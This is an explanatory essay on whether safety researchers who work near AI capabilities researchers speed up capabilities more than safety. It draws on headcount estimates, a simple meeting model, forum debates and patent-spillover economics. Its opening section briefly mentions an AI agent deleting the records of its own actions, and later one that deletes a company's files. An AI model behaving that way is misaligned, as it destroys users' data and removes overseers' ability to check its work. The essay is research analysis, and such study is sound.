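# Do co-located safety and capabilities researchers speed up capabilities more than safety?

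## What co-location means and how a speed-up is measured

AI safety research is meant to make artificial intelligence systems behave as intended, or to detect and limit harm from them. AI capabilities research is meant to make them able to do more, or to do the same tasks more cheaply. Both fields draw on machine learning, and many of the people in them live in the San Francisco Bay Area or London. Some safety and capabilities researchers also share an employer, usually a frontier lab, which is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI.

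People have long disagreed about whether this closeness helps safety. Safety researchers who work near the labs can study the newest models and learn how engineers build them. They also bring ideas and skills that may help the labs build more powerful models sooner. If they speed up the labs enough, moving them closer could leave the world less prepared when dangerous systems arrive.

### Two fields and their overlap

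Safety research includes testing whether a model will give users working instructions for making a pathogen. It also includes building a monitor to stop an AI agent, which carries out computer tasks by itself, from deleting the records of its actions. Capabilities research includes training a model on more data and more chips so that it solves harder problems, and rewriting the software so that the same model runs at half the cost.

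Reinforcement learning from human feedback is both safety and capabilities research. People compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and further training pushes the first model towards answers with high predicted scores. Safety researchers helped develop the method because it lets a system learn what people want even when nobody can write that down as a formula. It also helped turn programs that continued a text into assistants that customers would pay for.

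The definitions are based on purpose, so a project can count as safety research and still help capabilities research a great deal. This unintended help is usually called a capabilities externality.

### City, building and organisation

Co-location can mean working in the same city, in the same building or for the same organisation, and each arrangement gives researchers access to different things.

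Researchers in one city can attend the same talks, eat together and change employers without moving. In *Announcing our San Francisco office*, the British government's AI Security Institute said it wanted an office there to hire, work with its American counterpart and have more contact with AI researchers. A shared building adds daily and often accidental meetings, as in the Lightcone Offices, a former workspace in Berkeley for people concerned about risks from AI. But people who share a building and work for different employers may have signed contracts that forbid them to discuss their most useful results.

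A shared employer removes much of that barrier. Colleagues can often read each other's unpublished results and run experiments on models that outsiders cannot access, even if they work in different cities. Google DeepMind, for example, has staff in both London and California, so a safety researcher in London may know more about a colleague's work in California than about the work of a neighbour at a rival lab.

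### Where the two fields are now

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts safety staff by organisation. It estimates that technical safety research had about 620 full-time equivalents in September 2025, roughly double the same author's 2022 estimate of 300. A separate list of 45 organisations working on policy, governance and advocacy came to 489.

The post does not break these numbers down by city, but sorting its technical organisations by head office puts about 250 of the 620 in the Bay Area and about 120 in London. The larger Bay Area groups include Anthropic (40 people, by the post's estimate), METR (31), which tests what AI systems can do, and Goodfire (29), which studies the internal workings of models. London has the AI Security Institute (50), Google DeepMind (30) and Apollo Research (19). CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards* confirms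 that METR is based in Berkeley and Apollo in London. The sort is rough because it assigns all of Google DeepMind's safety staff to London, though some work in California.

The total is rough too. The author used web searches and an AI research tool to find organisations, then estimated staff numbers from their websites. The table lists Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. A commenter who works on technical safety at a university argued that the method misses many academics who do such work without calling it AI safety, and expected the undercount to outweigh any overcount.

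Estimates of the number of safety staff at the labs differ widely. In March, Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated that four labs had about 373 full-time safety staff, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees, with about 200 of them at OpenAI. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts 15 at OpenAI. Six months of hiring can hardly explain the gap. A more likely reason is that Olson included many kinds of safety role, while the other count included only teams that work full-time on technical safety research.

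The 3.4% figure also understates safety's share of research staff, because its denominator includes people who do no research. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry, found that sales and related roles had grown to 31% of Anthropic's job openings and 28% of OpenAI's. Headcounts are also hard to compare between labs. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's headcount includes support staff whose counterparts at Google may work outside Google DeepMind. A staff count may also be months old by the time a lab reports it.

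The best recent figure for capabilities researchers comes from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical workers through public information. Nolan (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that Zeki found 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten AI companies in August 2026. The figure excludes managers, sales staff and interns. It includes safety researchers, but they are too few to change it much. Compared with 620 safety researchers, the ratio is about 34 to one, or about 23 to one if Olson's count replaces the post's low figures for the labs. Both ratios are imprecise and leave out capabilities researchers at universities and other companies, but the capabilities field is plainly more than ten times larger.

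The gap does not seem to be closing. In the forum post's model, fitted to the years 2010 to 2025, technical safety staff grew by about 21% a year. Zeki's figures, which start in 2022, show research and engineering staff growing by about 97% a year at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic, both from a small base, and by 27% at Google DeepMind.

Zeki's published figures divide hiring by region, not city, so the number of capabilities researchers in the Bay Area or London is unknown. Office locations give some indication. OpenAI has its head office in San Francisco, and Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, gives a San Francisco address for its head office. In London, the labs are gathering around King's Cross, where Google DeepMind has long had its main office. OpenAI has leased 88,500 square feet there, according to MoneyWeek's *London's King's Cross*. TechRound's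 *Is London becoming the world's next AI capital* reported that Anthropic has taken space nearby that raises its London capacity from 200 staff to 800. These figures measure office space rather than the number of people working there, and many of the desks will go to staff who do no research.

AI research jobs in London used to be more concentrated in one company. Google DeepMind made 49% of the research and advanced engineering hires that Zeki recorded in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, and 18.6% in 2025–26. Safety researchers in London now have more labs within reach, and so do engineers who might want to change labs.

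### How knowledge crosses

When people who do related work gather in one place, one party's research can gain from another party's knowledge without paying for it. Economists call this gain a knowledge spillover. For example, an engineer might explain over lunch why a training run keeps failing, and save a safety researcher from another organisation a month of work. Within one company, the same employer pays both people, so it makes more sense to treat safety and capabilities research as the parties and ask what each gains from the other.

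An agglomeration effect is any change in productivity that comes from the number of similar workers or firms nearby. Spillovers are one cause, but a large cluster also makes it easier for employers to find rare skills and for specialised suppliers to stay in business. Safety organisations in the Bay Area might hire better people because the labs have drawn so many engineers there, even if the organisations and the labs exchange no ideas.

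Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to write down and passes mainly through contact or shared work. For example, an experienced engineer can often tell from the early behaviour of a training run whether to stop it, without being able to state the rule. Distance matters most for this kind of knowledge, because anyone with an internet connection can read a published paper the day it appears.

Conversation is the simplest channel between the fields, and people do not always have to work in the same city to talk. The *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), run by the safety organisation FAR.AI in July, brought together nearly 200 people from labs, universities, governments and safety groups for a day. People learn more from shared projects because they see how their partners work as well as what they conclude. The AI Security Institute, for instance, has a research agreement with Google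 DeepMind.

People who change jobs take everything they know with them. Nolan reports that of the researchers and engineers who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Published research can spread knowledge at any distance, but the labs control how much they publish. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers about generative AI. When a lab publishes less, outsiders depend more on the other channels.

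Beliefs can also spread between the two groups, and people and money can follow. Someone who comes to believe that AI will soon be very powerful and very dangerous may decide to join a lab or fund one. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, another forum post, complains that 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, listed jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic under AI safety on its job board, although some looked to the author like lobbying or engineering support. If the complaint is right, concern about safety supplied the labs with workers for other purposes, even though no research results were shared.

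### Three readings of "more than safety"

People who ask whether contact speeds up capabilities more than safety may be comparing different things. One is total progress, or how much additional research each field gets done. Another is proportional gain, the increase in a field's rate of progress divided by its rate before the change. A third is remaining time, or whether contact leaves safety researchers fewer years before dangerous systems arrive.

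An example with invented numbers shows how the answers can differ. One unit is the progress an average researcher makes in a year without contact between the fields.

| | Units per year without contact | Units per year with contact | Added units | Proportional gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 1,000 | 1,040 | 40 | 4% |
| Safety research | 50 | 60 | 10 | 20% |

Capabilities research gains more in total (40 units against 10), but safety research gains more proportionally (20% against 4%). Suppose that dangerous systems arrive after another 10,000 units of capabilities research. That takes ten years without contact and about 9.6 years with it, so safety researchers lose between four and five months.

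Total progress is the weakest of these measures. It assumes without reason that a unit of safety research is worth the same as a unit of capabilities research. It also almost automatically favours the larger field. If one field has 20 researchers for each researcher in the other, a tiny improvement per person in the larger field can add up to more than a much bigger improvement per person in the smaller one.

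The choice between proportional gain and remaining time is harder, and much of the real disagreement is about which to use. In the example, safety researchers complete about 577 units before dangerous systems arrive, against 500 without contact, even though they have less time. But this holds only if the whole field becomes 20% faster. Suppose that just a fifth of safety researchers work near the labs and that only they speed up by 20%. The field's rate then rises from 50 to 52, and it completes 500 units in the shorter time, the same as without contact. Some protective work may not speed up at all. If a treaty needs ten years of negotiation, a better view of the newest models doesn't shorten that, and the negotiators still have four or five months less to finish.

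### Why the evidence is indirect

Replacing the invented numbers with real ones requires knowing the counterfactual speed-up, which is how much sooner something happened than it would have without the cause in question. If a safety team publishes a training method in January that a capabilities team would otherwise have found in June, the safety team brought the method forward by five months, regardless of how valuable it turns out to be. The whole field moves ahead by five months only if the lack of that method was the only thing holding it back.

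No known study measures this effect between safety and capabilities research in either direction. One obstacle is that capabilities research, the larger field, is mostly secret. In *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, Finke used a language model to classify 378 blog posts and papers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by title, and found that safety's share was rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic. Commenters replied that the labs rarely publish the work that improves their best models, so no public source can show the true split. One added that Finke's program had not read a separate site where many of Anthropic's safety posts appear. If outsiders cannot see how much capabilities research a lab does, they cannot measure how much co-location with safety researchers speeds it up.

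The other obstacle is selection. Researchers choose where to work, and the most talented and ambitious may choose the Bay Area whatever their field. If researchers there get more done, the reason may be their talent and ambition rather than their proximity to each other. A convincing study would need a case where chance determined which researchers worked near each other.

Economists have found accidents of that kind among inventors and firms, for instance when a state changes its law on non-compete agreements, which bar employees from joining a rival for a set time. Their studies can show how far knowledge travels and how much a change of neighbours matters, but they mostly concern people who work towards similar commercial ends. By contrast, capabilities research is more than ten times the size of safety research, and part of the purpose of safety research is to restrain what capabilities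 researchers build. The history of AI research fits the case better, since it records which safety ideas the labs took up and which researchers went to work for them. However, a history of one method can seldom establish when someone else would have found it.

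## A simple model of which field gains more

A simple model can show which quantities matter, even without direct measurements. The model is illustrative, and its numbers are invented unless a source appears beside them.

### The threshold

Let N_S be the number of safety researchers and N_C the number of capabilities researchers. Each year, people from the two fields have M meetings with each other, where a meeting can be anything from a lunch to a joint experiment. The average meeting adds v_S to safety research and v_C to capabilities research, both measured in researcher-equivalents. One researcher-equivalent is the work that an average researcher in that field does in a year, so a meeting that saves someone a week of work adds about 0.02.

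Each field's proportional gain is its total gain from the meetings divided by its size:

- safety: g_S = M·v_S / N_S
- capabilities: g_C = M·v_C / N_C

Capabilities research gains more in proportion only if g_C is larger than g_S. The number of meetings is the same for both fields, so it cancels out and leaves this condition:

v_C / v_S > N_C / N_S

More meetings increase both gains but don't change which is larger. With 1,000 safety researchers and 10,000 capabilities researchers, capabilities gains more only if the average meeting helps capabilities research more than ten times as much as it helps safety research. The table shows the result of 2,000 meetings a year.

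| Work saved for safety per meeting | Work saved for capabilities per meeting | Safety's proportional gain | Capabilities' proportional gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1 week | 4% | 0.4% |
| 1 week | 10 weeks | 4% | 4% |
| 1 week | 15 weeks | 4% | 6% |

The smaller field has the advantage because every meeting needs someone from each field. The 2,000 meetings average two per safety researcher, but only one for every five capabilities researchers. The real threshold may be higher than 10, since available staff counts give a ratio of about 23 to 34 capabilities researchers per safety researcher.

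Both v_S and v_C can change over time. In the discussion of the forum post *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, one participant thought past AI research had probably contributed a good deal to alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). They expected later research to contribute less and less unless the wider field made alignment one of its aims. If so, v_S will fall as safety researchers' problems become more specialised.

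### Adding time

Proportional gains do not show whether safety research will be ready in time. Let T_S be the years of work that safety researchers still have to do at their present pace, and T_C the years until dangerous systems arrive at the present pace of capabilities research. A gain of g_S shortens T_S to T_S / (1 + g_S). For small gains, that saves about T_S·g_S years. Contact therefore helps safety finish first if:

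T_S·g_S > T_C·g_C

Suppose safety research needs 15 more years and dangerous systems are 10 years away. With the gains in the table's top row, safety researchers finish about seven months sooner and dangerous systems arrive about two weeks sooner. Safety research still finishes after dangerous systems arrive, but by about four and a half years instead of five.

When safety is behind, T_S is larger than T_C, so this test is easier to pass than the comparison of proportional gains. Here the threshold rises from 10 to 15. Safety can gain more in proportion and still fail the test, but only if it is already far ahead. With two years of safety work left and 30 years until dangerous systems, contact would shorten safety's lead by about two weeks, which hardly matters.

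In the example with 15 years of work left, contact still helps if more than one of those years consists of work that becomes 4% faster. The rest of the work, like treaty negotiations, does not have to speed up.

That is a low bar, but the calculation treats a month of faster safety research as equal in value to a month of delay. *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, a forum post against advancing AI in the name of alignment, drew a comment that weighs them differently. The commenter estimated the harm from capabilities externalities, as a share of the value of safety research, by multiplying three numbers:

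- A is the number of safety researchers divided by the number of all AI researchers, which the commenter put at 1% or 10% depending on the definition of safety.
- B is how much a safety researcher speeds up capabilities compared with someone who works on capabilities directly. The commenter guessed 10%.
- C is how many times worse it is to speed up capabilities by a month than it is good to speed up safety research by a month. The guess was 10, because lost time also hurts other protective work.

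The product is between 1% and 10%, so the harm is small compared with the benefit. But the commenter reported that many people in the safety community think B is closer to 100%, and some put it at ten times that for good alignment work. If A is 10%, harm and benefit are equal when B is 100%, and the harm is ten times the benefit when B is ten times higher.

The meeting model has almost the same structure, with N_S / N_C in place of A and v_C / v_S in place of B. Including C divides the threshold by C. If C is 10, the threshold in the example falls from 10 to 1. This cancels the effect of the researcher ratio, so a meeting does net harm whenever it helps capabilities more than safety. Two people who agree about what happens in the meetings can still disagree about co-location if one of them thinks that a great deal of other protective work needs the time.

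C also depends on when the lost time falls. A commenter on the same post argued that years close to dangerous AI are worth more because safety researchers can study the risky systems then. In the commenter's example, making AI look a year more advanced today brings dangerous systems forward by only half a year, since chips and trained staff take time to accumulate. If later years are worth twice as much as present ones, the loss and the gain cancel out. The commenter still thought faster progress had probably been harmful on balance since about the time of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

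*Technology Speed Limits* (2026), an economic model of how quickly society should scale up a risky technology, contains an assumption that points the other way. In one extension, people can develop remedies that make a dangerous technology safe, but the rate at which this happens falls, or at best stays the same, as the technology grows. Under that assumption, faster capabilities research can lengthen T_S as well as shorten T_C. Faster capabilities research may well bring both better test subjects and harder problems, and neither source shows which effect is larger.

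### What can reverse the result

The averages v_S and v_C can hide a few meetings that lead to breakthroughs and matter more than all the others. In the table's top row, capabilities research would need another 360 researcher-equivalents a year to match safety's 4%, which is 13 days of work for a field of 10,000 people. One idea from a safety researcher that put the whole capabilities field two weeks ahead would reverse the result for that year. If such ideas came once a decade, each would have to save the field more than four months. The usual candidate for such an idea is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

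Breakthroughs have such large effects because other people can copy them. Advice that helps only the person who hears it is worth the same however many colleagues that person has. But a method that saves every researcher 1% of their time adds the equivalent of 100 researchers to the capabilities field and 10 to the safety field, which is 1% of each. Field size then no longer matters, and the threshold is 1 instead of 10. Ideas that spread may be the model's most serious weakness, since they are partly why people value co-location. Secrecy makes this weakness less serious, because a method that never leaves one lab helps only that lab's staff.

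*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* adds that early advances compound, so a small push now could bring dangerous systems much closer. One of the post's defenders gave an example in the comments. If a discovery attracts an extra $2 billion of investment, and that amount grows by 20% a year, it becomes about $12 billion after ten years.

A commenter answered with the standard equation for exponential growth, dX/dt = kX, where X is the level of capabilities and k is a constant. A sudden 10% jump in X brings every later level forward by ln(1.1)/k years, whenever the jump happens. If X doubles every year, that is about seven weeks. More generally, if the pace of growth depends only on the current level, a jump brings later levels forward by the time the field would have needed to make the same progress without it.

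The commenter also questioned measuring a discovery's value in dollars. But the investment in the example matters because it raises the resources available for capabilities research as well as the level of capabilities, and the equation does not cover that.

In the meeting model, investment raises N_C. Capabilities research would overtake safety in the top row if a safety technique made AI products attractive enough for investors to fund another 360 capabilities researchers, an increase of 3.6%. Commenters on Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued about an effect of roughly this size. One thought it plausible that ChatGPT had led to $10 billion of investment, and the same exchange included a guess that total AI investment in 2023 was $200–500 billion. That would be 2% to 5% of the total. Only part of that would be due to a safety technique, and some of the money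 would have arrived later anyway. Investment also pays for safety staff, but if both fields grow by the same percentage, dangerous systems still arrive sooner.

People who change sides can reverse the result more directly. If 50 of the 1,000 safety researchers move to capabilities work, safety loses 5% of its staff and capabilities gains 0.5%. Even with the 4% gain from meetings, safety research is then 1% worse off than with no contact. In this example, capabilities gains proportionally more once safety has a net loss of 33 people, and a net loss of 40 cancels safety's gain. The loss also continues each year until safety organisations replace the people who left. Moves in the other direction help safety just as strongly, so the result depends on the net flow, which has to come from career data.

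A shortage of computing power usually favours safety. If capabilities teams already have more ideas than they can test on their chips, another idea adds little. If 10% more research effort makes capabilities progress only 3% faster, the 0.4% gain in the top row becomes 0.12%. A shortage of chips can limit safety research too, but the result would reverse only if extra effort produced less than a tenth as much extra progress in safety as in capabilities.

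The exception is an idea that gets more out of the same chips. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, an older talk about how fast AI might advance, estimated that better software had contributed slightly more to past progress than more computing power had. It also said that many improvements made after a model's main training run can be developed without large experiments. Safety researchers know that stage well because it includes RLHF, so v_C could be high there even when chips are scarce.

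A small field may also be unable to use all the help available to it. Suppose each researcher in either field can benefit from only five cross-field meetings a year. Safety research reaches its limit at 5,000 meetings, with a gain of 10%, while capabilities research has gained 1%. Further meetings help only capabilities research, until it reaches its own limit of 10% at 50,000 meetings. Its percentage gain never exceeds that of safety research in this example, but the extra meetings still do harm. People who already have some contact should therefore consider what another meeting would add, because the average benefit can look good long after safety research has stopped gaining.

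Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that alignment research has to proceed in sequence, with each insight building on the last, while a lab can divide capabilities research among many people. If he is right, extra help would soon stop shortening T_S. The commenter who proposed A, B and C disagreed and thought Soares had given no real evidence.

Headcounts also become a poor measure of research effort when AI systems do much of the work. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most areas of capabilities research will become ten times faster before safety research does, because they have clearer measures of success and rely more on engineering than on new insights. The paper is based on about a week of work and describes its model as highly uncertain. If the forecast is right, the ten years until dangerous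 systems in the example could shrink to one. A 4% gain in that year would give safety researchers about two extra weeks of progress when they still had 15 years of work to do.

### The "under 1%" estimate

In January 2023, a commenter on *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety* roughly estimated that if 10% of researchers worked on safety without worrying about helping capabilities, they would speed up overall AI progress by less than 1%. The commenter reasoned that 10% more capabilities researchers would probably speed up progress by only about 3%, because researchers get in each other's way and progress also needs chips. Safety researchers, who are not trying to speed up AI, should add less.

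The commenter was almost certainly Christiano, who formerly led OpenAI's alignment team. Someone who replied credited the commenter with early work on human feedback, and Christiano makes the same argument as the comment in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argues that safety researchers should normally account for a small part of capabilities progress, but accepts that the details of a particular case could change this conclusion.

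His estimate covers all the help that safety research gives to capabilities, wherever the researchers work, so co-location can account for only part of it. He also assumes a larger safety field than actually exists. Judging by the staff counts, there are about three safety researchers for every 100 people in capabilities roles. With that ratio and everything else unchanged, his estimate would fall to about 0.3%.

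*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argues that small accelerations add up if every alignment researcher dismisses their own. That is a fair warning to individuals, but the 1% is already the total for the whole safety field.

The reply about human feedback is harder to dismiss. Its author argued that some of the most valuable ideas come from safety researchers because they are unusually good at picturing very advanced AI and looking for new designs rather than just making existing models bigger. The examples were human feedback and interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, which the author thought might inspire better model designs. If a few safety researchers see where AI is going before most of the field does, their share of the staff is a poor measure of their influence.

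Christiano answered that capabilities researchers have plenty of clever ideas too, and that the field kept making the mistake of preferring them to spending more money on bigger models. To the extent that people concerned about safety had sped up AI, he thought they had done it almost entirely by correcting that mistake sooner, especially when OpenAI trained GPT-3. The people involved had set out to advance capabilities, so he did not count the speedup as a side effect of safety research.

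That distinction makes his 1% estimate defensible, but it matters less for co-location. If working near a lab leads people who care about safety to build more powerful models, the contact has sped up capabilities, whatever their job titles. In the meeting model, these people have moved from safety to capabilities. The estimate is therefore reasonable for ordinary research results but too narrow to measure everything that passes between the fields.

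### Directed technical change and differential development

v_S and v_C may not be fixed, because companies choose which ideas to develop. *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) analyses what makes new technology favour one factor of production over another, such as skilled over unskilled workers. The market size effect favours the abundant factor, because an invention that suits it has more users. The price effect favours the scarce factor, because the goods that depend on it sell for more. The price effect is stronger when one factor cannot easily replace the other, because scarcity then raises prices more.

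If we treat safety and capabilities researchers as the two factors, the market size effect favours capabilities. A lab with ten capabilities engineers for each safety researcher has more to gain from turning a lunchtime idea into a tool for the engineers than into one for the safety researchers. The ratio v_C / v_S would then rise with N_C / N_S, so a larger capabilities field would make contact less safe than the threshold implies.

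The price effect could favour safety if labs could not sell capable models without it. A company may refuse to buy even a very capable AI agent if it sometimes deletes the company's files, which gives the lab a reason to turn new ideas into safeguards. But customers pay for safety mainly to protect themselves. A disaster that mostly hurts other people affects a model's price much less, so the market gives labs less reason to prevent it. Acemoglu's framework also concerns inventions that companies make for profit, whereas many safety researchers work for charities and governments, so it fits co-location inside a lab better than contact across a city.

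*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) describes differential technological development as the idea that society should delay risky technologies while investing in research that reduces the danger, such as AI safety. By this standard, contact between safety and capabilities researchers can be worthwhile even if it speeds up both fields, as long as safety gains enough to make up for the time lost to faster capabilities work.

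In a 1955 essay quoted in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the mathematician John von Neumann argued that people can't hold back only the harmful parts of technology in the long run, because they are too intertwined with the rest. He wrote that attempts to keep military science secret succeed for perhaps five years.

His argument counts against any plan to share safety knowledge without helping capabilities at all. But contact can pass the test in the meeting model even if v_C is well above zero, as long as it stays below the threshold. Even temporary secrecy could be valuable when time is short. In the example where dangerous systems are ten years away, keeping a powerful idea from capabilities researchers for five years would cover half of the remaining time.

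The value of delay has limits too. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* assumes that each year of alignment research reduces the danger from AI less than the year before did, while every year brings a further chance that someone creates another dangerous technology, such as self-replicating nanotechnology. At some point, another year without advanced AI would do more harm than good. C, the weight on lost time, is therefore highest when safety researchers can still learn much from an extra year, and falls as they finish the most useful work.

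## What happens when researchers share a city or a building

The meeting model assumes that people learn something useful when they meet. Economists have tested for more than thirty years whether inventors learn from their neighbours. They usually rely on patents, because a patent gives a date, the inventors' home towns and a list of earlier inventions. Patents cover AI less well, since the frontier labs keep many of their best methods secret and safety researchers have little reason to patent theirs.

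### Local citations

In 1991, the economist Paul Krugman wrote that knowledge flows "leave no paper trail". Two years later, Adam Jaffe, Manuel Trajtenberg and Rebecca Henderson argued that patents sometimes provide one. People who apply for an American patent must disclose the earlier inventions they know are relevant, so a citation suggests that one inventor learned of another's work.

A simple count of local citations would exaggerate the effect of distance. Chip companies gather in Silicon Valley, so a chip patent from there will often cite another from there even if the inventors have never met. Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson therefore matched each citing patent with a control patent from the same technology class and about the same date that did not cite the patent it cited. They also excluded companies' citations of their own patents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of the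 citing patents come from the same city as the cited patent, and 4% of the controls do. The location of the industry explains the 4%, and the other six percentage points suggest that knowledge spread locally.

They found such gaps for countries, states and metropolitan areas. Atkin, Chen and Popov (2022), in *The Returns to Face-to-Face Interactions*, summarise the result as 3% to 8% fewer citations when the other inventor is in a different city. But the finding depends on how well the controls match. In 2005, Peter Thompson and Melanie Fox-Kean repeated the analysis with much narrower technology classes and found no clear local effect within the United States.

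Citations also can't show how much anybody gained. An engineer may cite a safety paper out of courtesy, or because it saved six months of work. Local citations don't prove that neighbours talk, either, because people who change jobs within a city also carry knowledge with them. But citations have a known direction, which would help in studying two unequal fields. Someone could count how often capabilities papers cite safety papers from the same city, and how often the reverse happens, although the count would miss the labs' unpublished work.

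### Inventors in larger clusters

If proximity helps, inventors should produce more when they have more neighbours. Moretti (2019) tested this in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (published in the *American Economic Review* in 2021), using data on 109,846 American inventors between 1971 and 2007, all in the top tenth by number of patents. Moretti defined a cluster as all the inventors in one city who work in the same broad field, such as computer science, and compared each inventor's output in years when the cluster was larger with their output in years when it was smaller.

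He found an elasticity of 0.0676, which means that inventors in a cluster 1% larger file about 0.07% more patents each year. In a cluster twice as large, each inventor files about 5% more (2^0.0676 ≈ 1.048).

Even this small elasticity can imply large differences in output, because clusters vary so much in size. In 2007, the Bay Area had 26% of all American inventors in computer science, 867 times as many as Gainesville, Florida, the median city. If the same elasticity held over the whole range, an inventor who moved from Gainesville to the Bay Area would produce 58% more patents. The gap between AI safety clusters is much narrower. By a rough staff count from 2025, the Bay Area has about twice as many technical safety researchers as London, so the same elasticity predicts that a researcher who moved there from London would produce only about 5% more.

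This prediction leaves out any effect of nearby capabilities researchers. Moretti counted only neighbours in the inventor's own field, and his calculation removes anything that affects every field in a city in the same year. This keeps him from mistaking the benefit of a new airport for a spillover. But if a city's computer scientists helped all its other inventors equally, the calculation would remove that help too.

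Moretti's paper also contains a natural experiment. In 1996, the film manufacturer Kodak employed about half of the inventors in Rochester, New York. Then digital cameras destroyed the market for film, and by 2007 the city's cluster had shrunk by 49.2% compared with other cities. Because the cause was a worldwide change in technology, Moretti could study how losing neighbours affected inventors unconnected with film. He excluded everyone at Kodak and everyone with photography patents. The other inventors in Rochester saw their yearly patent filings fall by 6% to 9% relative to inventors elsewhere. When he followed the same people from 1996 to 2007, including those who moved away, the fall was 20.6%, and larger with more controls.

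Lost orders from Kodak don't seem to explain this, because the estimated fall among the same people was even steeper after Moretti excluded the industries most likely to supply Kodak. But a 20.6% fall is hard to reconcile with his elasticity, which implies a fall of about 4.5% when a cluster halves. Losing half a cluster suddenly may do more damage than the average change in size. Something else may also have gone wrong in Rochester over those eleven years, and its effect would be hard to separate from that of the shrinking cluster in a study of one city.

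### The dispute over Moretti's result

The paper was the main evidence on technology clusters that Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, used when it made grants for housing policy. The funder hired the economist Michael Wiebe to extend the paper, but he reports in *Moretti replication published in AER* that he found ten problems instead. In March 2026, the statistician Andrew Gelman reported in *The Effect of High-Tech Statistical Analysis on the P-values of Top Researchers* that the *American Economic Review* had accepted Wiebe's comment on the paper.

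The two most serious problems concern the tests meant to show cause and effect. An event study compares inventors' output in the years before and after a move, to see whether it jumps when they arrive or was already rising. An instrumental variable is an outside influence on cluster size that should not affect an inventor's output in any other way. Moretti used the growth of local firms' laboratories in other cities, because a company expanding elsewhere will probably hire more people locally, whatever the local conditions.

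Wiebe (2026) showed that Moretti's event study did not use the change in cluster size from moving. When he included it, he found no effect. Moretti's instrumental variable used year-to-year changes, but his code did not sort the data by city, so it subtracted one city's figures from another's. When Wiebe calculated the changes within each city, the estimates were no longer statistically significant.

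Clusters could still have an effect despite these two results. Wiebe points out that the data may record some moves wrongly, which could hide a real effect in the event study, and an insignificant estimate may just be imprecise. Inventors in larger clusters do file more patents, but this may be because employers there hire people whose careers are already taking off, or because a local subsidy attracts inventors and also pays for their equipment.

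Wiebe also reversed the finding on quality. Moretti had measured quality by how often later patents cited an inventor's work. Zero has no logarithm, so he added 0.00001 before taking logs. This made the step from no citations to one two and a half times as large as the step from one to a hundred, so the result mostly reflected whether a patent had been cited at all. Wiebe used a method that can handle zeros and corrected a mistake that had inflated the figures for inventors with many co-authors. With these changes, citations per patent fell by about 5% when a cluster doubled in size. One possible reason is that companies in large clusters file more weak patents to use in lawsuits. Total citations still rose with cluster size, because the increase in patents outweighed the drop in citations per patent.

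| | Moretti | Wiebe |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of patents to cluster size | 0.068 | 0.059, possibly not causal |
| Event study of inventors who move | Output rises after a move to a larger cluster | No effect |
| Instrumental variable | Positive effect | Not statistically significant |
| Citations per patent in larger clusters | More | Fewer |
| Elasticity in the smallest and largest quarters of clusters | Almost the same | 0.019 and 0.143 |

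The last row matters for AI because the field's main clusters are very large. If the relationship is causal, doubling one of the largest clusters would raise the output of its top inventors by about 10%, twice Moretti's figure. But for the 90% of inventors outside Moretti's main sample, Wiebe found a small negative elasticity of −0.035. Large clusters may therefore raise the output of the most productive people while lowering that of others.

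None of Wiebe's ten objections concerns the Rochester result on Kodak, and his appendix does not re-test it. This unchallenged result is probably the best remaining evidence for a causal effect in Moretti's paper. Wiebe says that he emailed Moretti about the event study in July 2023 and never got an answer, but that Moretti later refereed the comment and gave useful feedback. Moretti does not appear to have published a reply.

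### Newer estimates for cities

Two studies from 2026 try to separate proximity from selection in other ways, and they disagree. *Marshall meets Bartik* (Murata and Nakajima, 2026) uses differences in state income tax. When New Jersey raises taxes on high earners, for example, some of its best inventors move to other states, such as California. The tax has no other obvious way to make inventors already in California more productive, so any gain there probably comes from the new arrivals.

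The study covers American patents from 1977 to 2009 and defines top inventors as the 5% with the most patents over the previous ten years. One additional top inventor raised patenting among the people already in the area by 6%. The increase was 4% among people who worked for a different employer and had never shared a patent with the newcomer. This suggests that knowledge crosses from one organisation to another.

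The 6% estimate can't apply everywhere, though. The part of Silicon Valley around Santa Clara gained about 22 top inventors a year. If each had raised local patenting by 6%, together they would have more than tripled it compared with a year without newcomers. The average area gained fewer than one every two years, so the estimate probably describes smaller places, where one exceptional person makes more difference. A tax rise may also push less prolific inventors to the same destinations, and their patents could then add to the local total.

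Jin, Kermani and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation Spillovers Within Firms and Within Cities*, found that inventors at other firms in the same city had almost no effect on an inventor's output. They linked patents to the employment histories of more than 500,000 inventors, which let them see the years in which people patented nothing. At first they found the same pattern as Moretti, with more output in cities that had more inventors in the same field, but it largely disappeared once they accounted for how many inventors each firm employed. Moretti had allowed for lasting differences between firms but not for changes in their research staff. Jin and colleagues conclude that productive firms and inventors choose large cities, which makes the cities look more helpful than they are.

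Inside firms, the effect was substantial. When the number of inventors at a firm rose by 10%, each inventor's output, measured in patents weighted by citations, rose by 2.2%. The benefit came from colleagues in the same field, while additional inventors from other fields had an effect close to zero.

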